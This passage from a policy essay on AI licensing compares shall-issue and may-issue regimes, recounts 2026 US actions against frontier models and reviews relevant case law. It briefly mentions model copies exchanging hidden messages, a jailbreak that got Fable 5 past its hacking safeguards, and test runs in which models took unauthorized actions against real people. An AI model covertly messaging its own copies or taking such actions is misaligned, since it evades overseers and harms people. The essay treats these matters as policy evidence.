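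A licensing law puts a ceiling on what officials can demand if it requires them to approve qualified applicants and caps the conditions they can attach. A requirement that no official can waive, such as an outside audit, is a floor. Some may-issue proposals, which let officials refuse qualified applicants, have a floor but no ceiling, including the Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft.

A floor restrains a regulator who is too lenient. If she chooses t − b, the same calculation in reverse shows that the best floor is b, with the same loss as before. The legislature doesn't need to know in advance whom she will favor, because it can publish both limits. If her bias could be 0.2 in either direction, the legislature would let her choose anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose the regulator has a grudge against Larkspur and a friend at an established lab, and the two companies apply with equally dangerous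 models.

| Danger, and right strictness | Larkspur, free judgment | Larkspur, with limits | Established lab, free judgment | Established lab, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The ceiling protects Larkspur from the harshest treatment, and the floor stops the regulator from waiving everything for her friend. But for a model of medium danger, the limits have no effect, and the gap between the two companies is as wide as it would be without them. The calculation includes only errors in strictness, so a legislature that also values equal treatment for its own sake has a reason to set narrower limits.

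At a danger of 1, the regulator treats the two companies equally but too leniently. The ceiling limits her exactly when the danger is greatest. If the messages that copies of Larkspur's model left each other were a sign of extreme danger, she couldn't go above 0.8, even if she had forgotten her grudge. The floor affects only safer models, so it doesn't make her any less lenient toward the lab's most dangerous one.

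The limits above depend on knowing the size of the bias, which a legislature rarely does. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that the principal should then set one cap for all agents, rather than offer them different amounts of discretion, if large mistakes do disproportionate enough harm to the principal. The limits also depend on the bias being the same at every level of danger. Ball and Gao report that Melumad and Shibano found in 1991 that a continuous range remains best if the bias changes only mildly, but that the principal should permit just two decisions if it changes sharply. For a license, these might be approval on standard terms and refusal.

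### When leniency costs far more than strictness

Under squared error, being too strict and being too lenient by the same amount are equally bad. That is clearly wrong if leniency could lead to an engineered pandemic. We can instead assume that being too lenient is 100 times as bad as being too strict by the same amount. The number is arbitrary, but any large one changes the results in the same direction.

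For a regulator with a strict bias of 0.2, the best ceiling rises from 0.8 to 0.98, which barely restricts the regulator. The best single rule rises from 0.5 to 0.91. An overly strict regulator does better than that rule if its bias is below about 0.52, but a lenient one does better only if its bias is below about 0.05. Even for a regulator with a lenient bias of 0.05, the best floor rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

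If catastrophes dominate the calculation, the law should leave officials free to refuse licenses but give them very little freedom to waive requirements. This may-issue regime with strict minimum criteria would leave Larkspur almost unprotected. The model also understates the harm of an unjustified refusal, because it counts the refusal only as an error about one product. It leaves out the lost competition and the fact that other founders may decide not to criticize the agency. Someone who thinks these harms are large should use a much smaller number than 100.

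### A regulator who doesn't see the danger

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows t exactly, which overstates what any AI agency would know. Ball and Gao study an agent who investigates at a cost and either learns the state or learns nothing. A biased regulator who learned nothing would choose 0.5 + b if the law let her, and that choice is worse than the fixed rule. If she learns the danger of half the models, her judgment does better than the rule only if her bias is below about 0.20, compared with 0.29 for a regulator who always knows. If she learns it for a quarter of them, her bias has to be below 0.14.

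Strict limits can make this problem worse, since a regulator has little reason to investigate if she can't legally act on what she finds. Ball and Gao show that the best law may therefore set a higher ceiling than it would for an expert who already knew the danger. It may also forbid the middle options, including the one an uninformed regulator would prefer. When danger is evenly distributed, as it is here, this is the best design whenever the bias is 0.25 or less. A licensing statute could apply it by banning routine conditional approval. Officials would then have to choose between light and heavy treatment, which would give them a reason to find out which was right.

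That seems risky for frontier models. An understaffed agency might still fail to investigate, and would then have to choose between two treatments it expected to be wrong. The more useful lesson is that a legislature that narrows an agency's discretion may also reduce how much the agency learns about AI.

Ball and Gao also find that a slightly biased agent can serve the principal better than an unbiased one. When the two would prefer different decisions without information, the principal can forbid the agent's preferred decision and still allow its own. This makes staying uninformed worse for the agent, with less harm to the principal. But in their worked example the ideal bias never exceeds about 0.045, so the finding does not justify using a regulator whose bias is anywhere near 0.2.

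### Discretion can attract the lobbying that creates bias

The model takes the regulator's bias as given, but companies can try to change it. An established lab has much more to gain from lobbying an official who may refuse Larkspur a license than one who must grant it. Laffont and Tirole (1991) analyze how interest groups influence a regulatory agency in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, and conclude that the way to counter this influence is to reduce the groups' stakes in regulation. A ceiling does this in licensing by limiting how much a captured regulator could harm a competitor.

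This could reverse the earlier comparison. A regulator with a bias of 0.2 loses 0.040 and looks better than the fixed rule. If her discretion attracts enough lobbying to raise her bias to 0.3, she loses 0.090 and the rule is better. A legislature that measured officials' bias under a strict rule, when companies had little reason to lobby them, would underestimate how biased they would become with more discretion. Fixed limits don't end lobbying, since companies can lobby the people who write them.

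Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, and they measure inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress. If this carries over to AI, it weakens the case for discretion. Congress's limited knowledge of frontier models gives it a reason to delegate, but also makes it harder for Congress to notice when the agency has started to serve the companies. Lefebvre and Martimort, in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures*, argue that the scope for capture, and hence the right amount of discretion, depends on whether the agency and the interest group share information. An AI agency would get much of its information from the developers it licensed.

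Outsiders can provide some protection against collusion. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988) compares two mandates for a regulator who might side with the industry, in a setting where advocacy groups can use a public hearing to try to change the rule she proposes. Which mandate is better depends on how much damage collusion would do and how effective the advocacy groups are. The same reasoning favors giving an AI agency more discretion if it has to publish its criteria and hear objections before it decides, because advocacy groups have very little to object to when the criteria are secret.

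## How unpublished criteria allow favoritism, and the American cases of 2026

When licensing criteria are unpublished, an official who wants to help one company at another's expense has several less visible ways to do it than refusing a license. Most of them leave no decision that the injured company could challenge.

An official can favor one company by delaying a competitor's approval. Suppose Larkspur and an established lab submit equally dangerous models on the same day, and the agency clears the lab's model in two weeks and Larkspur's in five months. By the time Larkspur is cleared, the lab has signed up the customers. Without a published deadline, Larkspur can't show that the agency broke a rule.

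She can also set different conditions in private. The lab might have to send a monthly report, while Larkspur has to switch off its model's best features. Each company sees only its own terms, and neither has much reason to publicize them if it will need the official's approval again next year.

Unequal standards of evidence are harder to spot. The agency might require a full expert evaluation before holding back the lab's model, but hold back Larkspur's because of a phone call. Either standard could be sensible on its own, so the unfairness appears only when someone compares the two files.

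The phone call may come from a competitor. A large company that meets officials every week can easily mention a flaw in the model of a smaller rival such as Larkspur, and the flaw may be real. But Larkspur has nobody in those meetings to mention the flaws in the large company's model, so officials hear only about the flaw in Larkspur's.

Fear can lead companies to change their behavior without any action by the official. If Larkspur's founder sees another critic's product disappear for two weeks, the founder may stop criticizing the agency, or accept limits that no law requires, before anyone asks.

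Publishing the criteria wouldn't stop all of this, because a competitor can report a real flaw under any rules. But outsiders could at least check two decisions against the same text. In the summer of 2026, people outside the American government had no such text.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides which models are above the threshold. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

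The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Several press accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

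The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. The benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities, so under that wording a model that was very poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered.

The disclaimer of licensing establishes only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license. Another provision leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and a third provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the disclaimer if an agency restricted its model under another law.

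Outsiders lost a source of evidence around the same time. Officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

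### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to fewer users, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

On June 12, a Commerce Department directive barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States (Kahn, 2026) and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm and that the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group suing the government for records, says in its *Memorandum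 of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Most of what the public knows about the reason comes from Anthropic. By its account, the letter gave no specific details, and officials described their evidence only verbally. They were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. It also said that it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the U.S. government and others before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

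This account comes only from Anthropic, which wanted to get its product back on sale. A U.S. official confirmed that the directive existed, but the government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests, according to Bove (2026). "Alignment" could refer to the model's safeguards or to the company's politics.

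Just Security thought the directive was most likely one of Commerce's private license letters. The department fairly regularly sends these to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but this one covered every foreigner in the world. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export law because it controlled the mere use of a model. It is doubtful how far a court could review such a letter.

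In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) gives a second-hand account of what prompted the directive. He writes that another company discovered the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and he cites a Wall Street Journal article that traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and U.S. officials. Although this looks like a competitor using its access, reporting a security flaw to the government is normally responsible, and Amazon later joined Anthropic in drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would be odd if it meant Anthropic harm.

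Commerce first restored selected partners' access to Mythos 5. On June 30, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026), and to let outside security researchers submit possible jailbreaks for review. The Cato Institute notes that Fable 5 also came back with guardrails that limit its abilities and make it fall back on weaker models more often.

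These measures may all have been sensible, but the public learned of them from Anthropic, and Sexton complains that the administration never outlined what had made the model safe. Other developers can't tell which measures Commerce required, which Anthropic volunteered, and which they would have to copy.

### A request to OpenAI

The government asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on June 26 the company launched the model for a small group of partners only. In a notice quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI attributed the limit to the government and said it had told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release on July 8, according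 to an Axios report that the Center also quotes. OpenAI had waited 12 days, compared with the 18 days that Anthropic's models had been under export controls.

The Center is certain, and probably right, that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That doesn't prove the company agreed out of fear, because officials may also have shown it evidence of a danger. Protect Democracy points out that there was no public order in OpenAI's case, and nobody has published the list of trusted partners or the criteria for joining it. If OpenAI did agree out of fear, the government got the same result as a restriction without having to defend one.

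Officials may have treated GPT-5.6 more mildly because it wasn't on sale yet, so a request to wait was enough, whereas people all over the world were already using Fable 5. Still, they could have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before ordering it to, and Anthropic's statement mentions no such request.

### A framework that only some companies had read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House confirmed this two days later but wouldn't reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it. The benchmarks were classified, but the framework itself was not. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) quotes an official who told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had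 commented on a draft.

Officials presented the final version to invited companies on August 4. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that companies that weren't invited were not told what it contained. A few details leaked. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk. However, one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that it does not clearly define the capabilities or the risk. Developers should submit models that are close to launch, and a mixed group of administration officials reviews them. During the review, the company's employees may have only limited access to the model.

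If these reports are right, Larkspur could ask whether its model is covered, but it couldn't check the answer. The threshold is classified, the key terms are vague, and the order gives it no right to challenge the decision. A company that commented on the draft would know roughly what the officials had in mind and could plan its training and launch dates around that.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Nolan found that people disagreed about whom this helps. Developers of open models would face fewer obstacles to release. But some of them expected customers to prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved, in which case Larkspur could lose business without applying for anything.

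On September 9, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others warned that sharing it only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026) makes the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations. None of these sources shows that a newcomer has lost a launch or an investor because the framework was withheld, which would be hard to show while the rules are secret.

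The White House still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its next public step was a one-page accord, which six technology companies signed on September 29. The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. In October, the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

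On December 3, officials and the six companies agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines are fairer than the private terms of June because they are public and apply to all six companies. But the accord, as these accounts describe it, contains no test that a model must pass before release, so it doesn't replace the missing criteria.

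### What critics on the left and right concluded

The Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute disagree about much, but both describe the result as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center presents no evidence that either has happened. It concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them too.

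The Center calls the June 12 directive a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. That seems fair as a description of the policy, but the two are legally compatible because the order did not change Commerce's other powers.

The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the informal version worse. Under a vetting law passed by Congress, officials would have to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish their reasoning and allow appeals. In the June cases, companies negotiated in private, and Cato calls the process "essentially undisputable". In August, Cato (2026) added that the framework would not even reveal which companies had been invited to take part.

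Cato also infers that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for weeks before launch. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case supports the more worrying conclusion that a company can cooperate with the government's testers and still lose its model because other officials receive a phone call.

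Sexton proposes mandatory vetting with clear rules. He argues that "relationship-based" decisions at least appear politicized, and asks whether a similar call about GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order. His claim that the two models have similar capabilities is important to this argument, but he supports it with a software company's comparison of their coding skills, which is weak evidence of how dangerous either would be if hackers used it. The digital rights group EFF likewise argues that other models with similar offensive abilities faced only the voluntary scheme.

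Sexton also cites an April essay in The Economist in which the policy writer Dean Ball argued for a "light touch" on AI and proposed private auditors. They would check developers' safety claims under a government license and might balance oversight with commercial incentives. Ball wrote before the June directive, but his proposal looks more attractive after it, since an auditor's written finding would be harder to manipulate than an official's impression of a phone call. Sexton warns that auditors paid by the labs might become rubber stamps.

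### Bias, danger or haste

Commerce restricted Fable 5 and left GPT-5.5 on sale. The officials may have been biased against Anthropic, Fable 5 may have been more dangerous, or the officials may have acted before they had time to compare the two. Each explanation fits the known facts reasonably well.

| What happened | If officials were biased | If Fable 5 was more dangerous | If officials acted in haste |
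|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5 | They were punishing Anthropic | A jailbroken Fable 5 would give the public the abilities of Mythos 5 | They had a report about one model and hadn't examined the other |
| The letter gave no details, by Anthropic's account | They had no good reason to give | Details would have helped attackers | They hadn't worked out the details |
| Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days | Anthropic had made concessions | Anthropic had improved its safeguards | They had now examined the model properly |
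| OpenAI got a request instead of an order | It was on better terms with the administration | GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale | They had learned to raise concerns before a launch |

People had good reason to suspect bias. In March, Anthropic had filed two lawsuits over its designation as a national security supply chain risk. It alleged that the government was retaliating because Anthropic had refused to allow unlimited use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully automated weapons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). But Commerce lifted its controls within three weeks, and by August Anthropic was one of three companies commenting on the draft framework. Neither would probably have happened if officials had simply wanted to destroy the company, but both might have happened if officials had wanted concessions and got them.

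The danger explanation is stronger than Anthropic's statement suggests. The company argues that the demonstration found only minor flaws, which other models could also find. But an official would worry about what else the same technique might unlock, especially since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath. Later evidence also suggests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can differ. Nolan reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these actions came from a few connected behaviors, the institute had switched off key safeguards, and nobody in Washington could have known about the results in June.

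Haste would explain the 90 minutes, the verbal evidence and the use of a rule about foreigners that also cut off Americans. The explanations can also be true together. An official who dislikes a company may sincerely believe a report about it that she would have double-checked if it had been about a friend. In that case, the company would be treated unfairly even though the danger was real.

The directive by itself is only weak evidence of bias. Haste aside, if an outsider starts out thinking bias and honest concern equally likely, the update is small. Biased officials would restrict only Fable 5 with a probability of, say, 0.6. Honest officials would do so with a probability of 0.5, since the outsider has no idea which model is more dangerous. After the directive, the outsider's probability of bias should rise from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

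Now suppose the government had published a scale for jailbreaks and both models' scores. If the scores were equal, honest officials would restrict only Fable 5 perhaps one time in 20, and the probability of bias would rise to about 92%. If Fable 5 had scored as clearly more dangerous, honest officials would restrict it alone 95% of the time, and the probability of bias would fall to about 39%. These inputs are invented, but the direction of the changes doesn't depend on them much. Published criteria can clear honest officials as well as expose biased ones, so an honest administration that keeps its criteria secret loses a way to show that it acted fairly.

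A scale of this kind is plausible, since Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Quartz, it would grade a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how broad that ability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy the jailbreak is to discover.

### The case for the government

The government acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Its own framework wasn't due for another seven weeks, and Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous model. Under a strict shall-issue law, Fable 5 might well have passed its tests and stayed on sale until someone changed the criteria. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials apparently feared, leaving the model on sale for those weeks could have caused far more harm than an 18-day interruption. Even Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, though through a transparent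 and fair statutory process.

Some secrecy is also reasonable. Attackers could learn how to use a working jailbreak from a published description, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published hacking benchmark. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories accept that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework.

But the need for speed justifies only a delay in giving reasons, and that need had passed by June 30. Commerce could then have described the type of threat, the steps that had resolved it and whether other models had the same weakness, without publishing the jailbreak itself. This is roughly the guidance Just Security had asked for.

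When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so a legislature could have written a criterion for jailbreaks in advance. The June directive is good evidence that officials need a way to act quickly when the law has a gap, but weaker evidence that they need freedom to judge dangers nobody foresaw.

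## What a refused applicant can ask a court to review

A developer refused a license can usually sue, but what it can win depends on the wording of the licensing law. A court can decide whether the developer qualified if the law requires officials to approve qualified applicants, but it has much less to check if officials may refuse anyone.

### When the government owes someone a license

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). In 1968, a state university in Wisconsin hired David Roth to teach for one year, and then told him, without giving a reason, that it would not rehire him. Roth believed the university was punishing him for criticizing its administration. The Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property "without due process of law", which usually means notice and a hearing. The Court ruled that Roth had lost no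 property. To have property in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it", based on something like a statute or a contract. Roth's appointment ended on June 30, and no law set criteria for rehiring him.

The justices contrasted Roth with welfare recipients. A statute defined who was eligible for welfare, so recipients had a right to a hearing where they could try to prove their eligibility. Larkspur, the hypothetical newcomer, is in roughly the same position as the welfare recipients under shall-issue licensing, and as Roth under may-issue licensing.

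The comparison is imperfect because the welfare recipients were already getting payments. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court said it had never held that first-time applicants have a claim to benefits that due process protects. But a footnote in *Roth* cites a 1926 case about a man who wanted to practice before the Board of Tax Appeals. The board had published eligibility rules but kept the discretion to refuse anyone. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the rules gave the man an interest that due process protected, and that the board could use its discretion only after a fair investigation, notice and a hearing. The Court decided the 1926 case on other grounds, so it is weak support. Still, it suggests that publishing criteria gives applicants some protection even if officials may refuse people who meet them.

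The word "shall" doesn't guarantee an entitlement either. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005, reproduced on FindLaw), a Colorado law provided that police "shall arrest" people who violate restraining orders. Police ignored a mother's repeated calls, and her husband murdered their three daughters. The Court found that she had no entitlement to enforcement, partly because police have traditionally used discretion even under such laws, and partly because it was unclear what the officers had to do. Larkspur would have a better argument, since a license goes directly to the applicant. But similar vagueness would hurt its case if the criterion were "no unreasonable danger to the public", because nobody can say with confidence who meets that standard.

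Even without an entitlement, Larkspur would have two possible claims. The first is for a hearing. In *Roth*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the government must give someone a chance to answer before it damages their good name with a charge such as dishonesty. A finding of bad character under New York's A3356 might therefore give Larkspur's founder a right to a hearing, while a refusal without reasons would not. The second claim is retaliation. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, the Court held that officials may not deny someone a benefit because of their protected speech, even if they had no right to the benefit.

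The founder would have to prove that the director refused the license because of his attacks in the press, which is difficult if she never has to give a reason. Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Roth*, objected that without a statement of reasons a lawsuit was the only protection against this kind of punishment. The majority held only that the Constitution didn't require a statement of reasons in Roth's case, and took no position on whether universities would be wise to give one.

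### Larkspur sues under each regime

Most challenges to a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). An agency that denies an application must ordinarily give a brief statement of its grounds, and a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of AI licensing, Mark and Scher (2025) list the faults that courts look for. An agency may have relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or given an explanation too implausible to attribute to a difference of expert opinion.

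Suppose the director refuses Larkspur's license and cites the evaluator's note about copies of the model leaving each other messages.

| | Precise criteria, agency must approve | Precise criteria, agency may still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| What Larkspur must prove | It passed the audit, filed an incident plan and scored below the limits | The director had a forbidden motive, or her explanation doesn't fit the evidence |
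| What the agency must explain | Which criterion Larkspur failed | Why refusal was reasonable despite the scores |
| What the court can order | The agency must issue the license, if nothing else is left to decide | The agency must decide again, and may refuse again for better reasons |

Larkspur should win under the shall-issue law, even if the messages were a sign of real danger. It would probably lose under the may-issue law, even if the director cared only about her grudge, because judges seldom question whether a plausible explanation is the real one. The Supreme Court did so in 2019, when it rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. But the challengers in that case had thousands of pages of internal documents, and Larkspur might never get similar evidence.

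If the statute gives a court no standard to apply, the APA may rule out this kind of review. A may-issue law therefore protects applicants better if it at least lists the facts officials must consider.

Larkspur could also point to an established lab that received a license for an equally dangerous model. The precedent is *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). A village would not connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she gave it a 33-foot strip of land, but it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Court let her sue for unequal treatment even though she belonged to no disadvantaged group. Mark and Scher think such a claim is highly unlikely to defeat an AI license refusal. That seems right for may-issue licensing in particular, because in 2008 the Court rejected such claims by public employees. It reasoned that some decisions depend on subjective, individual judgments.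 A company can show unequal treatment much more easily if the agency has scored both models on the same test.

Delay is harder to challenge than refusal. A court can compel an agency to act if the agency has delayed unreasonably, but judges tend to be patient when the statute sets no deadline. When courts do intervene, they generally order the agency to make a decision but leave the outcome to the agency.

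### Are due process concerns negligible?

Mark and Scher call due process concerns about AI licensing "negligible" in their summary, but later warn that licensing may raise such concerns and advise legislators to define when a developer's entitlement begins. They doubt that courts would find an entitlement before a model exists, though they note that money already spent on development could create an expectation.

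The summary is fair if it means that courts probably won't strike down AI licensing as such, but it understates what an agency would owe each developer, especially one that already has a license. Georgia used to suspend the licenses of uninsured drivers after accidents unless they put up money to cover possible claims. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required the state to first hold a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be liable. An AI agency that wanted to revoke Larkspur's license would normally have to give the company a hearing first too.

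Courts decide how thorough a hearing must be by weighing the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far additional procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Courts have allowed officials to seize diseased food without a prior hearing, and Mark and Scher reasonably expect them to be at least as flexible about a dangerous model. If the danger was real, due process would therefore not have prevented a sudden order such as the one against Fable 5, but it could require the government to justify the order soon afterwards.

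They also suggest that licenses should expire unless renewed, so that the government isn't burdened with an indefinite entitlement. But Roth lost his case because his appointment had expired. If Larkspur's license ran for a year and the law set no criteria for renewal, the director could let it lapse without the hearing that revocation would require. Expiring licenses are useful because they let officials re-examine a model, but they protect against favoritism only if renewal is shall-issue too.

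### Licenses to speak

Courts are much stricter when a license controls speech. Ronald Freedman, a theater owner in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censorship board. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court still reversed his conviction, because the board faced no deadline and the law left it to the exhibitor to go to court. The Court held that a film censor must prove that the film is unprotected, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a court.

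In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court applied a related rule to permits for newspaper boxes on sidewalks. The mayor of Lakewood, Ohio, could deny a permit or add any terms he thought necessary and reasonable. He had to give reasons, but a finding that the box was not in the public interest was enough. The Court let the newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit, because a publisher who fears such an official may soften its coverage even if he never abuses his power. *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) extended the rule to fees. A Georgia county let an administrator charge up to $1,000 a day for a parade permit, with no fixed standard for setting the amount. The Court struck down the ordinance even though the group that sued had been charged only $100. Larkspur would want the same protection against an agency that could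 set its conditions freely.

*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) shows how much discretion the speech rule allows. Chicago required permits for large events in its parks, whatever their message, and listed 13 grounds on which officials "may" refuse. The organizers of a marijuana rally argued that "may" let officials waive the rules for groups they liked. The Court upheld the ordinance and said that judges should deal with such favoritism when a pattern appears. Officials had less discretion than they would under a may-issue AI law, because they could forgive a violation but could not refuse an applicant who had committed none. Even so, favored groups could get waivers for some time before a pattern became visible.

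Mark and Scher infer from *Thomas* that an AI license wouldn't need procedural safeguards if it ignored the content of speech. They are right about the special safeguards from *Freedman*, but the Court in *Thomas* still required adequate standards that a judge could enforce.

The Supreme Court applied the same ideas to gun permits in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). New York gave permits to carry handguns in public only to people who showed "proper cause", which its courts interpreted as a special need for self-defense. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement. The majority explained in a footnote that its reasoning didn't imply that the shall-issue laws of 43 states were unconstitutional, since these appeared to contain only "narrow, objective, and definite standards". It took the phrase from a 1969 case about a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama,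 where officials could refuse a parade permit on grounds as vague as public welfare or morals. The majority also left open challenges to shall-issue laws with very long waits or exorbitant fees.

New York lost *Bruen* because the Second Amendment protects a right to carry guns. The ruling does not require every license to be shall-issue, meaning granted to anyone who meets set criteria. No amendment mentions training AI models, so an AI developer could use the distinction between shall-issue and discretionary licensing only if its own activity were constitutionally protected, most plausibly as speech.

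### Is a model speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The closest precedent is an export case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government license to publish the source code of his encryption program abroad. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, partly because licensing officials had too much discretion, but its opinion is no longer binding.

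Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect it to protect text that people produce with a model. The status of a license to release a model is therefore unclear, because a release includes both the weights, which are probably unprotected, and the ability to produce text that probably is protected.

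A developer who won this argument could still lose the case. If a safety test counts as a restriction on what a model may output, such as instructions for making a bioweapon, the government has to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Supreme Court accepted such an interest in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. Tests of a model's actions, such as copying itself without permission, would probably face a standard that is easier for the government to meet, and courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does.

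Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong First Amendment protection. This seems sensible even for someone who thinks weights are not speech. Clear criteria, deadlines and quick access to a court would help a license survive a speech challenge, and also help prevent favoritism. The drawback is that an agency would find it harder to refuse a model over a danger like Larkspur's messages.

### Authority from Congress, and the export exception

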